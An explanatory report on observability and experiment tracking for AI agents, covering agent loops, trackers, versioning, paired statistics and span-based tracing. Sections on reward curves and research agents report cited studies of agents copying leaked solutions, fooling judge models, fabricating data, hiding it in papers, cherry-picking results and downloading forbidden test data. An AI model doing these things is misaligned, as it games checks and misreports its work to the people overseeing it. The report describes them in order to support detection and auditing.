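# Monitoring deployed AI agents with experiment tracking and observability tools

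## What experiment trackers and observability tools do

An experiment tracker is software that records every run of training or testing a model, with its settings, measurements and output files. An observability tool records what an AI system does after release. The two started out as separate products for separate groups of engineers. Today the same company often sells both, and markets much of what it sells for AI agents, which are systems that can look up records, edit files and move money on someone's behalf.

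### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop. On its own, a language model produces text and nothing else. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping software around it that treats certain pieces of that text as instructions. The loop goes like this:

1. The surrounding software sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a description of each tool the model may use.
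2. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs.
3. If the model wrote a tool call, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and chooses again, until it writes a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

An agent run is one execution of the whole loop, from request to final answer. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes some common additions to this loop. Many developers have the model write out a "thought" before each action, a pattern called ReAct. Most agents also have a short-term memory, which is the text in the model's current input, and often a long-term memory, which is a database the agent searches when it needs to. With a shared format called the Model Context Protocol, developers don't have to rewrite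 the connection to each tool for each new model.

Tool calls matter most for finding out what an agent did. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, describes the tool call as the point where model output becomes action, such as a search, a shell command, a database write or a payment. An agent can't take back a wrong payment in its next message, as it could a wrong sentence, because the money has already left the account.

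In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent with three tools: one looks up a customer's orders, one returns the shop's refund policy, and one issues refunds through the payment processor. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Her account has two recent orders, the kettle and a more expensive coffee machine. In a good run, the agent looks up the orders, picks the kettle, checks that the policy covers items that arrive broken, issues the refund and writes to the customer. The model chooses these steps one at a time during the run, rather than following a sequence set by a programmer, and it might choose different steps if the customer's message were slightly different.

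### Why ordinary monitoring misses agent failures

For decades, engineers have monitored web services mostly by tracking the share of requests that fail and how long each response takes. A server answers each request with a status code, where 200 means success and codes in the 400s and 500s mean failure. This monitoring works well enough for conventional programs because a programmer wrote every path the program can take, so if no step fails, the result is usually right.

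An agent can give a wrong answer even when the request succeeds and every component works. *AI agent observability*, a guide from Sentry, which sells monitoring software, gives the example of a request that returned status 200 after 4.2 seconds. The agent made five model calls to handle it. At the third call it picked the wrong tool, the tool returned outdated information, and the model then summarised that information accurately.

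*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 survey, describes two cases with more at stake. In one, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move a medical appointment, but to keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Each tool call returns a success code, so a detector that scans logs for errors misses the fault, which is the order of the calls. In the other case, an agent handling an expense claim reads the receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the reimbursement without a technical fault. But it misclassifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, and the company pays for it.

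Neither the survey nor Sentry gives incident data for these cases, so they don't show how common silent failures are. Snowflake, a data company with its own agent-monitoring product on the way, also warns that an agent can finish without an error and still retrieve the wrong information, but it gives no rate either. Still, it is hard to dispute that such failures can happen, because a status code indicates whether a tool ran, not whether the agent should have run it.

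Some agent failures produce explicit errors, which ordinary monitoring catches. Wang and colleagues describe a refund scenario in which one agent decides whether the customer is eligible and passes its finding to a second agent, which calls the refund service. The first agent labels a field "reason" where the service expects "refund reason code", and the service rejects the request with status 400. Log monitoring would flag the rejection at once, but the error appears at the refund call, one step after the agent that caused it.

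Another difficulty is where the record comes from. Wang and colleagues point out that in conventional software, fixed rules generate the logs and measurements, and engineers can treat them as reliable. In an agent system, a language model produces or passes on part of that data. If the model misreads an order, the log may record the misreading as fact.

### Monitoring, observability, testing and blocking

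Vendors often use "monitoring" and "observability" for the same product, but the words mean different things. Monitoring means watching for problems that someone has already thought of. For example, an engineer might set an alert for when a tool fails more than one time in ten. Observability means recording enough that an engineer can later investigate a problem nobody foresaw. The shop may not have thought to set an alert for refunding the coffee machine instead of the kettle. But if the record holds every tool call with its inputs, then after the first complaint someone can work out what happened and search for other customers with the same problem.

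Sentry distinguishes roughly between dashboards, which display overall figures such as error rates, costs and how often each tool fails, and traces, which are linked records of all the steps in one agent run. An engineer can use a trace to find the model call or tool call that went wrong. Sentry, which sells both, argues that teams need both.

Before release, teams test agents on cases they have prepared. Weights & Biases' *Observability and continuous improvement for production agents* claims that teams have tried to perfect agents offline, only to see reliability collapse in production through failures that no offline test could have caught. The page gives no figures, and the company sells tools meant to address this problem. A weaker version of the claim is still easy to accept, because a test set contains only situations that somebody imagined, and customers can bring others.

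Blocking means changing what the agent does. Weights & Biases' *Agents* describes "guardrails" that modify an agent's inputs and outputs when they detect harmful or inappropriate content. A tool that only records would log an incorrect refund but not stop it.

A small experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much this difference matters. They wrote 32 tasks, some of which involved processing orders much as in the kettle case, and ran each three times, for 96 samples. Of these, 72 contained a deliberate mistake, such as selecting the wrong order, skipping the policy check or relying on an outdated observation. Every change to an order left a permanent audit entry, so an agent that changed the wrong order could correct it afterwards but could not erase the record of changing it. To pass, a run had to end in the correct state and avoid unsafe operations along the way.

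With no intervention, 25% of the samples passed, the same share as had no planted mistake. When the agent was allowed to repair its work after a failed run, 99% ended in the correct state, but only 50% were free of unsafe operations, the same share as without repair. When a detector monitored the run and interrupted the agent partway, the share free of unsafe operations rose to 87.5% and the overall pass rate to 85.4%.

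The detector caught all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean ones. The researchers had planted the faults themselves, so no one should expect results nearly this clean from live traffic. Recording was on in every condition, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of recording by itself. It does show fairly clearly that timing matters. Even with the detector running, some runs failed because the agent had done something irreversible before the next check. A payment from a shop's account can easily be irreversible.

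### From training charts to agent traces

To train a good model, researchers run the training many times with slightly different settings. Experiment trackers grew out of the need to record which settings produced which result. Google released TensorBoard in 2015 alongside TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, so that researchers could see charts of a training run as it progressed. Weights & Biases, a start-up from 2017, and MLflow, which the data company Databricks released as open-source software in 2018, went further and stored the settings, measurements and files of many runs for comparison.

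Then developers began to build applications on language models that others had trained. They had no training run to track, but they still had to compare versions of their instructions, tools and models, and see what each version did with a given input. Experiment trackers already stored similar information. Wang and colleagues trace this shift through the names engineers gave their work. "MLOps" covers data pipelines, training, deployment and drift, which is the gradual mismatch between a model and the changing data it receives. "LLMOps" extends that to applications built on language models, and "AgentOps" is their term for keeping agents running reliably and safely.

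Weights & Biases has two products. A Risk.net profile, *Weights & Biases*, says Models is for organisations that train and fine-tune models, and Weave is for software developers who want to track and evaluate language-model applications. Weave has since focused more on agents. According to Weights & Biases, it now organises its records into sessions, turns, steps, tools and sub-agents, because earlier tools suited single calls better than long exchanges among several agents.

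### Four kinds of tool

Wang and colleagues compare 17 tools for agent systems and say that many others do similar things. The tools' functions overlap so much that it is easier to group them by where they came from than by what they do.

- Extended trackers began with the training of models. MLflow and Weights & Biases are the main examples. MLflow now supports custom measurements for agent systems.
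- Tracing products for language models had no earlier life in training. Langfuse is among the most active open-source ones. LangSmith combines tracing with evaluation and the management of test data, and is strongest for agents built with LangChain, a popular framework. Arize Phoenix belongs here too.
- General software-monitoring suites already watched servers and websites, and their makers have added agents. Sentry can record calls made through more than ten agent frameworks after a few lines of set-up code. Grafana Cloud is another example, and so is Observe, now part of Snowflake.
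- Open standards are shared formats for the records themselves. OpenTelemetry, long established in ordinary software monitoring, has conventions for naming a model call, a tool call or an agent run, so that any product that follows them can read the data. OpenInference and OpenLLMetry supply conventions and recording code in the same spirit.

The general suites have only recently begun to offer finished products for monitoring agents. Grafana Labs' *AI Observability in Grafana Cloud* presented a public preview that had begun as an internal hackathon project. According to Grafana Labs' *Say goodbye to black-box agents with Agent Observability* (2026), the finished version became generally available on July 30, 2026, and adds "agent sessions" as a new type of data beside the metrics, logs, traces and profiles that the suite already collected. In September 2026, Snowflake's equivalent for Observe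 had not yet reached private preview.

### Who owns Weights & Biases now

CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, agreed to buy Weights & Biases, the best-known experiment tracker, in early March 2025 and announced on May 5 that it had completed the purchase (CoreWeave, 2025). A year later, CoreWeave's observability layer for agents was built on the tracker's technology, with Weave as the product (Techzine, *CoreWeave combines training and inference for more powerful AI agents*). In June 2026, the company added ARIA, an agent for automating AI research (Riley, 2026, *CoreWeave debuts ARIA agent to automate AI research in Weights & Biases*).

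Product names are still changing. On September 30, 2026, CoreWeave (2026) launched Forge, a single environment for building and improving models and agents. Forge includes Weights & Biases Models, which keeps its name, and adds Agent Lens, a new observability tool for agents in production. CoreWeave doesn't mention Weave in the announcement, so it is unclear whether Agent Lens will replace it. CoreWeave also says there that Agent Lens detects 20 percent more critical failures than a general-purpose language model, but names neither the model nor the test. In its product menu, CoreWeave (2026) still marks Agent Lens as a preview.

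CoreWeave presents observation mainly as a way to improve the product. *CoreWeave Forge speeds up the AI improvement loop* (Faye, 2026) lists the stages of Forge's cycle as run, observe, curate, improve and evaluate, and reports that the company's vice president of product marketing considers speed of learning the most important measure. Somebody checking whether an agent harmed a customer needs the same records, but may need the one unusual run that a team looking for common patterns would skip. The purchase also means that one company can both host an agent and hold the record of what it did. This is convenient for engineers but less suitable for anyone who wants the record to come from an independent party. Open standards help somewhat, because a customer can send the same data to a second product.

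### Record, keep, score, explain

Suppose the shop's agent has refunded the coffee machine. To discover the refund and respond to it, the shop depends on a series of steps that began well before the complaint.

The shop has to record which version of the agent was running, how the team had tested it, which steps the agent took, and what actually reached the payment processor. It has to keep that record complete and unaltered, perhaps for months, while protecting the customer details inside it. It also has to score the runs. Staff can't read thousands of transcripts a day, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones, often with the help of a judge model, a second language model that grades the agent's work. Finally, an investigator has to explain why the agent chose the wrong order, so that the team can fix the cause. Scoring and investigation both depend on the original record. If nobody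 recorded the inputs to the refund call, no judge model can mark the refund as wrong, and the investigator has only the customer's complaint to go on.

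## How experiment tracking records the making of an agent

If a shop's AI agent issues a wrong refund, the shop can't explain the error until it knows which version of the agent issued it. Over a few months, the shop's team may rewrite the instructions, change the model and add a tool, and each change produces a slightly different agent under the same name. Experiment trackers save a record of every experiment run, so the team can tell these versions apart.

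### One run from start to finish

Suppose the team has rewritten the refund agent's instructions and wants to test them on 200 prepared customer requests. An engineer adds a few lines of code to the test script to record the test. Weights & Biases' *Create an experiment* describes four steps for doing this, and closing the run is a fifth.

1. Start the run. The first call opens a new record inside a project, with optional notes and tags such as "baseline". According to Weights & Biases' *REA Group Onboarding Guide*, the run also captures the versions of the software libraries, details of the hardware and the state of git, the program most developers use to keep a history of their code. Git gives each saved state of the code an identifier, known as a commit.
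2. Save the settings. In ordinary training these include the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. For the refund agent, the team would save the name of the model and the text of its instructions.
3. Log measurements. The script sends values to the tracker as it goes, each with a step number, and the tracker plots them. A training script might log accuracy after every update. The shop's test script might log how many cases have passed so far.
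4. Save files as artifacts. An artifact is a file or folder stored under a name and a version, such as "refund-tests:v3". The 200 test cases would be one artifact and the transcripts of the agent's answers another.
5. Close the run. Weights & Biases marks a run as finished when its block of code ends, and as failed if the code raises an error.

The tracker also links runs and artifacts into a lineage, a graph with arrows leading from inputs to each run and from the run to its outputs. As Weights & Biases' *Explore and traverse an artifact graph* explains, an engineer can start from any artifact and trace back to the run that produced it, or forward to the runs that used it. So if an engineer finds a mistake in the shop's test set, they can use the graph to find the test results that the mistake may have affected. NVIDIA's *Artifact Lineage & W&B Integration* describes the same method at a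 much larger scale, with a lineage that traces its Nemotron language models from raw data to finished model.

The graph depends on the script declaring its inputs. If the script reads the test cases directly from disk instead of requesting the artifact through the tracker, the run still produces a score, but no arrow connects that score to the test set.

A status of "finished" is also weak evidence that the experiment was good. *Beyond Execution* (2026) tested an automated auditor on 30 attempts to reproduce published research and identified five kinds of failure that a program's exit code can't reveal. The most common were incomplete execution, at 53.3%, and a silent weakening of the planned procedure, at 20.0%. In the shop's case, a script that skipped 50 of the 200 requests could end without an error and report a good success rate on the rest.

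### Runs and versions

One run doesn't always correspond to one version of an agent. The inspect-wandb tool sends results from the Inspect evaluation framework to Weights & Biases, and according to its documentation, one evaluation command generally produces one run, even if the command tests several models. A single version may also go through dozens of test runs before release.

MLflow gives each version of an agent its own record. Since MLflow 3, it has moved from organising everything around runs towards an entry called a LoggedModel, which can represent a whole agent despite its name. MLflow's *Version Tracking for LLM Applications and AI Agents* describes the LoggedModel as holding references to one version's code, configuration, test results and traces. It usually only points to a git commit for the code, but MLflow's *Version tracking* says that it can also bundle the code itself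 for deployment.

Developers often test code before committing it, so the latest commit doesn't match what ran. MLflow can detect uncommitted changes and save them with the version. Weights & Biases can record much the same information through settings, artifacts and lineage, but the team has to decide which combination counts as "version 2 of the refund agent".

### What to save for an agent

The code, data and settings cover most of what matters for a model trained from scratch. An agent's behaviour depends on more things, some of which may be outside the team's code. A useful record of a test of the refund agent would include at least the following.

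| Item | What to save | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Provider and exact model version | The provider replaced the model between two tests |
| System prompt | Full text of the standing instructions | Someone deleted the sentence about checking which item broke |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions, input formats and the code behind them | A new description led the agent to issue refunds sooner |
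| Retrieval data | The refund policy and any other documents the agent can search | The agent followed a policy that has since changed |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limits and the random seed, if there is one | The new version makes more varied choices |
| Test set | Every case and its expected outcome | Easier cases raised the score |
| Scorer | The checking code, or the judge model and its instructions | A more lenient judge raised the score |

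Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each word is, and a seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. A success rate means little without the test set and scorer used to measure it, though neither is part of the agent.

In MLflow's own example, the second version of a customer-support agent adds a system prompt, lowers the temperature and halves the limit on answer length. If that version scored higher, the record would show all three changes but not which one had helped. The team would have to test them separately.

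*Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) proposes a log entry for every model call, containing the model's identity, its configuration, and cryptographic hashes of the prompt and response. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, which lets an auditor check that a prompt presented later matches the original without the log exposing it. But nobody can rebuild a lost prompt from its hash, so the shop would still have to keep the text somewhere.

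### Comparing two versions on 200 cases

If the old version of the refund agent passes 164 of the 200 test cases (82%) and the new version passes 174 (87%), MLflow can display the results side by side. Choosing between the versions still involves some guesswork, despite the MLflow project's claim that objective metrics "remove guesswork from version selection". The 200 cases are only a sample of what customers might ask, and a different 200 could have produced a different gap.

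Both versions faced the same cases, so the team can compare them case by case. Suppose both pass 159 cases and both fail 21. The new version passes 15 that the old one failed, and fails 5 that the old one passed. Only those 20 cases distinguish the two versions. The usual approximate calculation is:

- Difference: (15 − 5) / 200 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.
- Standard error: √(15 + 5 − 10²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.022.
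- 95% confidence interval: 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.022, or roughly 0.7 to 9.3 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true difference in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. This one starts just above zero, so the new version is probably better, though perhaps by less than a point. If the team had kept only the two percentages, it would have had to treat them as coming from separate samples. The interval would then run from about −2.1 to 12.1 points, and the team couldn't rule out that the new version was worse. This is a good reason to save every case's result as an artifact, not just the average.

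Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, used a similar paired method to check whether further training had improved their agents. They randomly resampled the test tasks 100,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain each time. On 500 software-repair tasks, one model's score rose from 67.4% to 68.6%, but the interval for the gain was −1.6 to 4.0 points, which is compatible with no gain. A newer model's score rose from 70.2% to 79.0%, with an interval of 5.8 to 11.8 points.

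They also kept repeated attempts at the same task together when resampling. The shop should do the same if it runs each request three times, because three attempts at one request give less information than three different requests. It might also count a case as passed only if all three attempts succeed, since a customer gets only one attempt.

The interval isn't enough to decide whether to release the new version. If one of the five newly failed cases involves refunding an expensive item by mistake, it may outweigh several of the improvements, and somebody has to read the transcripts to find out. If the team tried 20 prompts on the same 200 cases and kept the best, some of that prompt's lead would be luck, and the simple interval would be too optimistic. If the tracker has kept all 20 runs, a colleague can at least see how many prompts the team tried and ask for a fresh test.

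### Transcripts beside the reward curve

Some teams train the model itself through reinforcement learning, as well as rewriting its prompts. The model attempts each task several times, a program or judge model gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The tracker plots the average reward at each training step. A rising curve means the agent is earning more reward, and the team hopes it is also getting better at the task.

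Zhang and colleagues found that in one early training run, some agents earned rewards by finding reference solutions left in the environment instead of doing the work. This happened in 12.33% of all attempts at one type of programming task, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned any reward. Copied solutions pass the tests just as genuine ones do, so the copying is visible in the transcripts, which record the agents' steps, but not in the reward curve. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

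A judge model can also be fooled. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model under training increasingly claimed that its answers met the marking criteria, even when the required explanation was missing, and the judge could give such answers high scores. The researchers searched responses from different stages of training for these claims, then had a judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to produce far too many critiques, so its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

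Reward can also stay flat while an agent improves. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents harder tasks as training went on, so the reward on three of the four task types didn't have to rise as the agents improved. The agents' scores on four separate benchmarks peaked at step 130 or 150 and were lower for the last saved model, at step 200.

The training software has to label and store transcripts before engineers can view them next to these curves. verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, can send transcripts to Weave, MLflow or Trackio. verl's *Trace Function Usage Instructions* says that each transcript carries the training step, the task and the attempt number, so an engineer who sees a sudden jump at step 400 can pull up the attempts from that step. Weights & Biases' *Weave in workspaces* describes a panel that shows the transcripts on the same screen as the charts. With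 MLflow, according to verl's documentation, the transcripts aren't attached to the training run, so the engineer has to look for them separately.

Comparing attempts at the same task from different training steps can show what the training changed. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to evaluate server suppliers but forbids it to place orders or contact them. At step 20, the agent decides that its instructions allow it to submit a procurement report to the finance system, and it submits one. At step 200, it notices that nobody asked for this and saves the report locally instead. The score rose from 0 to 1, and the transcripts show that the agent scored 0 at first because it misread the task.

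According to verl's documentation, training can produce dozens of gigabytes of trace data a day, so verl has an option to keep only a random sample. In its example, four worker processes each choose five tasks per step and save all four attempts at each, for 80 transcripts. That would be enough to find a cheat that occurs in one attempt in eight. A cheat that occurs in one attempt in a thousand would appear on average once every 12 or 13 steps, and somebody would still have to recognise it. Weights & Biases notes that Weave tracing works only with verl's asynchronous mode of generating attempts, so a team using the synchronous mode would have the curve but not these transcripts.

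### From a complaint back to a version

When the customer complains about the coffee machine, the engineer looks up the trace of that agent run and finds the agent's version. MLflow automatically attaches the version to every trace once a developer declares which version is active. In Weights & Biases, the developer can link the trace to the exact version of a model or dataset. The engineer can then use the version to find the commit, the prompt and the test results the team relied on when deciding to release it.

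The engineer then compares this version with the previous one. If the only change was a shorter system prompt, the engineer can run the customer's request on both versions in a test environment. If only the new version chooses the coffee machine, the most likely cause is the sentences removed from the prompt. If both versions choose it, the fault is older than the release, and the test set probably had no case like this one.

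This works only if the label is right. If someone edits the prompt on the live server and forgets to register a new version, the trace will point to a prompt that the agent did not use.

### Why a rerun may not repeat the failure

Weights & Biases claims that its versioning of code, data and metadata lets developers "reproduce any task in the agent lifecycle". A team that trained and hosts its own model may come close. The claim is too strong for the refund agent, which probably relies on another company's model.

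Providers change hosted models and sometimes withdraw them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, planned to test two automated research systems with their default models. One system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code, but Anthropic had deprecated that model in August 2025, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. Saving the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in a tracker would let a later team identify the model but not run it.

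The agent may choose differently the second time, even with the same model, because its words come from random sampling. Suppose it picks the wrong order in one attempt out of 20. Ten reruns would then have about a 60% chance of showing no mistakes, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

The shop's data has also changed. The coffee machine is now marked as refunded in the customer's account, so the order lookup no longer returns what the agent saw, and a rerun with live tools might refund the customer again. Engineers can avoid both problems by feeding the agent the original tool results, as they do when testing a suspected cause, but only if somebody saved them. The saved transcript of the original run is therefore often better evidence than any rerun.

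### How much logs add to a finished paper

Luo and colleagues studied agents that do research. Given a question, these agents propose a method, write code, run experiments and write up the results. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 can both do this without human help. A reader of the finished paper is roughly like a shop manager who has only the agent's final message, so the study helps measure how much the rest of the record adds.

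The researchers invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, which couldn't have been in the models' training data, and looked for four kinds of flaw.

- Choosing easy benchmarks. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each of 20 datasets, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest group, against 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty.
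- Leaking test data into training. Neither system did this. But both sometimes used only part of the data or made up new data, and left this out of the paper. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs where deliberate errors in the labels should have capped it at 80% or 70%.
- Reporting only the flattering measure. The researchers found no sign of this, though the choice of measure depended partly on the order in which the instructions listed them.
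- Selecting results after seeing the test scores. Researchers are supposed to hold back test data for a final check. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, leaving the other scores alone. The AI Scientist v2 then selected the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, compared with never before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory the share rose from 1% to 10%.

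They then measured how well an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot these flaws. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, and they planted some of the rarer flaws by hand.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Clean projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
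| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The F1 score combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. The improvement was largest for leaked test data, where correct verdicts rose from 45.5% to 80.0%, probably because the code shows which data the program trained on, which a paper can leave out.

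Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated research. Their results support this, but an auditor that wrongly flags three in ten clean projects can't be relied on for the final decision. They supplied logs and code together, so the overall figures don't show how much each contributed. When they planted a data leak, they also edited the logs to match it, which may have made those cases easier to detect than real ones.

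### Follow-up studies in 2026

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect with newer models. Their research agent saves a checkpoint of its code, data and reasoning at every step. They took 50 claims from its final reports, falsified 25 of them, and asked an auditor to find the false ones, repeating this with five different selections. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 score of 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone.

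The same auditor did less well on the records of two other research agents, and some of its misses had to do with how those records were organised. In one case, a report had inflated a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits noticed, because the data summary pointed to another file that held the true number. In another, a report had dropped a warning about reusing data for both selection and final evaluation. The evidence was still in the logs but scattered across several experiments, and all three audits missed it. Queen and colleagues were comparing their own system with its rivals, so their results call for some caution, but these misses suggest that keeping every file isn't enough if nothing links them.

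They also tested the method with eight human reviewers, who had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and code, and only one of the 21 problems they reported matched a planted error. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent to question, and 14 of the 33 problems they reported matched. Eight people is a small sample, and the second group had the checkpoints and the audit agent together, so the result doesn't show which helped more.

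Checkpoints let researchers recover from a failure without discarding the work done before it. An audit agent checking an earlier run found that the research agent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, tightened the restrictions and continued from there.

Few outside reviewers get a record this complete. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code. It argues that a link to code isn't enough without the environment, scripts and data needed to rerun the result, and that a proper trace should also include the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) points out that authors may submit a different implementation of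 a comparison method from the one that produced their published numbers. *FARS* (2026) provided more than most, giving its reviewers the code, experiment logs and raw output of every AI-written paper.

Auditors can also use such records to count how often a system's stated conclusions don't match the sources, code or experiments behind them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch "claim drift" in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. They found rates of 3.6% to 16.7% in their own system, and higher rates in the three systems they compared it with.

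A complete record can still document a badly designed test. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) makes this point about traces that faithfully record a biased benchmark. In the shop's case, if every customer in the 200 test cases has only one order, the tracker will record a high success rate and all the transcripts behind it, but the agent will never have had to choose between a kettle and a coffee machine.

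## How an agent run is traced step by step

Once the refund agent starts dealing with customers, the shop needs a trace of every run, showing when each step began and ended and which step started it. In 2010, Google described Dapper, a system that followed a single request through many servers in much the same way.

### Traces, spans and parent links

A trace consists of spans, and each span is the record of one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call. Besides its start and end times, a span contains:

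- a trace identifier, which is the same for every span in the agent run
- a span identifier, which no other span in the run has
- a parent link, which is the span identifier of the step that started this one
- attributes, which are named values such as the model's name
- a status, which shows whether the step ended in an error.

The span for the whole run, called the root span, has no parent. The agent's program usually sends spans separately, and they may reach the observability tool out of order. The tool gathers the spans with the same trace identifier and uses their parent links to arrange them in a tree.

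### The refund agent's trace

In this invented run, a customer wants a refund for a broken kettle. The agent looks up her orders and calls the refund tool, which does not respond within ten seconds. The agent tries again, and the tool reports success. The table also shows the number of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that model providers charge for. The prices, also invented, are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

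| Span | Parent | Step | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Tokens in | Tokens out | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | Agent run | 0.0 | 16.0 | 6,300 | 300 | $0.0156 | OK |
| B | A | Model call: asks for the orders | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1,200 | 40 | $0.0028 | OK |
| C | A | Tool call: order lookup | 1.0 | 0.3 | | | | OK |
| D | A | Model call: asks for a refund | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1,600 | 60 | $0.0038 | OK |
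| E | A | Tool call: refund | 2.4 | 10.0 | | | | Error: timeout |
| F | A | Model call: asks for the refund again | 12.5 | 1.0 | 1,700 | 60 | $0.0040 | OK |
| G | A | Tool call: refund | 13.5 | 0.8 | | | | OK |
| H | A | Model call: writes to the customer | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1,800 | 140 | $0.0050 | OK |

The tool calls sit under the agent run, even though the model asked for them, because the agent's own software carried them out. The totals in row A come from the rows below it:

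- Input tokens: 1,200 + 1,600 + 1,700 + 1,800 = 6,300.
- Output tokens: 40 + 60 + 60 + 140 = 300.
- Cost: 6,300 × $2 / 1,000,000 + 300 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0126 + $0.0030 = $0.0156.
- Time: the seven steps took 15.7 seconds, and the agent's own code took the other 0.3.

Anyone who adds up the whole cost column, including row A, counts every model call twice and gets $0.0312.

The input grows with each call because the agent resends the entire conversation to the model. Call D's input contains the 1,200 input tokens from call B, the 40 tokens that the model wrote in reply and 360 tokens of order data. The shop therefore pays for the same standing instructions four times during the run.

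The trace also shows how the timeout affected the run. If the refund had gone through on the first attempt, the agent wouldn't have needed call F, and call H would have been 100 tokens shorter. The run would have taken 4.9 seconds and cost $0.0114. The timeout added a negligible amount to the cost, but it made the customer wait 11 seconds longer.

Row A has the status OK because the agent recovered and finished, so a chart of failed agent runs would omit this run. An engineer would have to search for failed tool calls to find it. The trace doesn't show whether the refund that timed out went through anyway. If it did, the customer has been paid twice. The trace also has no span for the refund-policy tool, so either the agent skipped the policy check or it used a tool that nobody had set up for tracing.

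### How instrumentation creates spans

Instrumentation code, not the model, creates these spans. It opens a span just before each step and closes it just after. Developers can add this code in several ways.

The most direct method is a decorator, a label that a programmer puts above a function to wrap extra code around it. With a decorator on the refund function, every call produces a span, and the function works as before. Each decorator takes about one line, but the programmer has to remember to add one to every function that matters.

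A developer can also wrap the client library, the code a program uses to call a model. Cloudflare's *Tracing*, from the documentation of its agent platform, gives an example for one such library, the AI SDK. A single command wraps the SDK's four functions for generating text and objects, and opens a span for the agent before any model or tool work begins. The developer still has to supply the agent's name with each call, because a direct call to the library doesn't include one.

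Wrapping the library may not capture the refund, because the shop's own code often contacts the payment processor. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes this point about tools in general, and encourages developers to manually instrument any tool calls that automatic instrumentation doesn't cover.

Finally, many teams use a framework that runs the agent loop for them. Such a framework can offer callbacks, which let outside code run at set points, such as before and after each tool call. An instrumentation package can use these callbacks to record both model calls and tool calls. According to Cloudflare, the frameworks Think and Flue produce the standard spans with no additional set-up.

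According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), whoever writes that package must find suitable places in the framework to attach to, match the framework's operations to shared names, test the result, and maintain it as the framework changes. Doing this for each new framework takes so much time that OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it. Engineers review the agents' plan and code, and a separate program checks the resulting telemetry.

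### How the identifiers travel

Inside one program, the tracing library tracks which span is open and uses it as the parent of the next one. When the agent calls a tool or another agent on a different machine, that machine has no access to this information, so the caller has to send the trace and span identifiers with the request.

For web requests, the usual method is the W3C Trace Context standard. The request carries a "traceparent" header containing the trace identifier and the identifier of the caller's span. The receiving program gives its own spans the same trace identifier and records the caller's span as their parent. If the shop ran its order lookup on a separate server that did this, span C would have a child span for the server's work, and perhaps another below it for the database query. The payment processor is another company and is unlikely to send its spans to the shop, so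 spans E and G will probably have no child spans for the processor's work.

Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol need a similar arrangement. Wang's post for the AI gateway company TrueFoundry, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), says that OpenTelemetry has defined how trace context should pass between the agent and such a tool, but that not every implementation follows the definition. When a coding agent starts another program on the same machine, there is no web request to attach a header to, so the agent can pass the identifiers through environment variables, which are settings that the new program inherits. In 2026, OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilise that method.

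Sub-agents appear in the same tree. In an example from Sentry, a research agent makes three model calls and runs two tools, then hands its findings to a writing agent by calling a third tool. The writing agent's span sits under that call, with its own model call and tool call below it. The two agents use models from different companies, and the tree shows which agent made which call.

A conversation can also spread over several traces. Cloudflare's platform produces one trace for each turn (one request and its response), so a customer who writes back the next day starts a new trace. A conversation identifier on the spans links the two traces. Honeycomb, an observability company, sells a view that combines several agents and traces into one timeline, according to IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb*.

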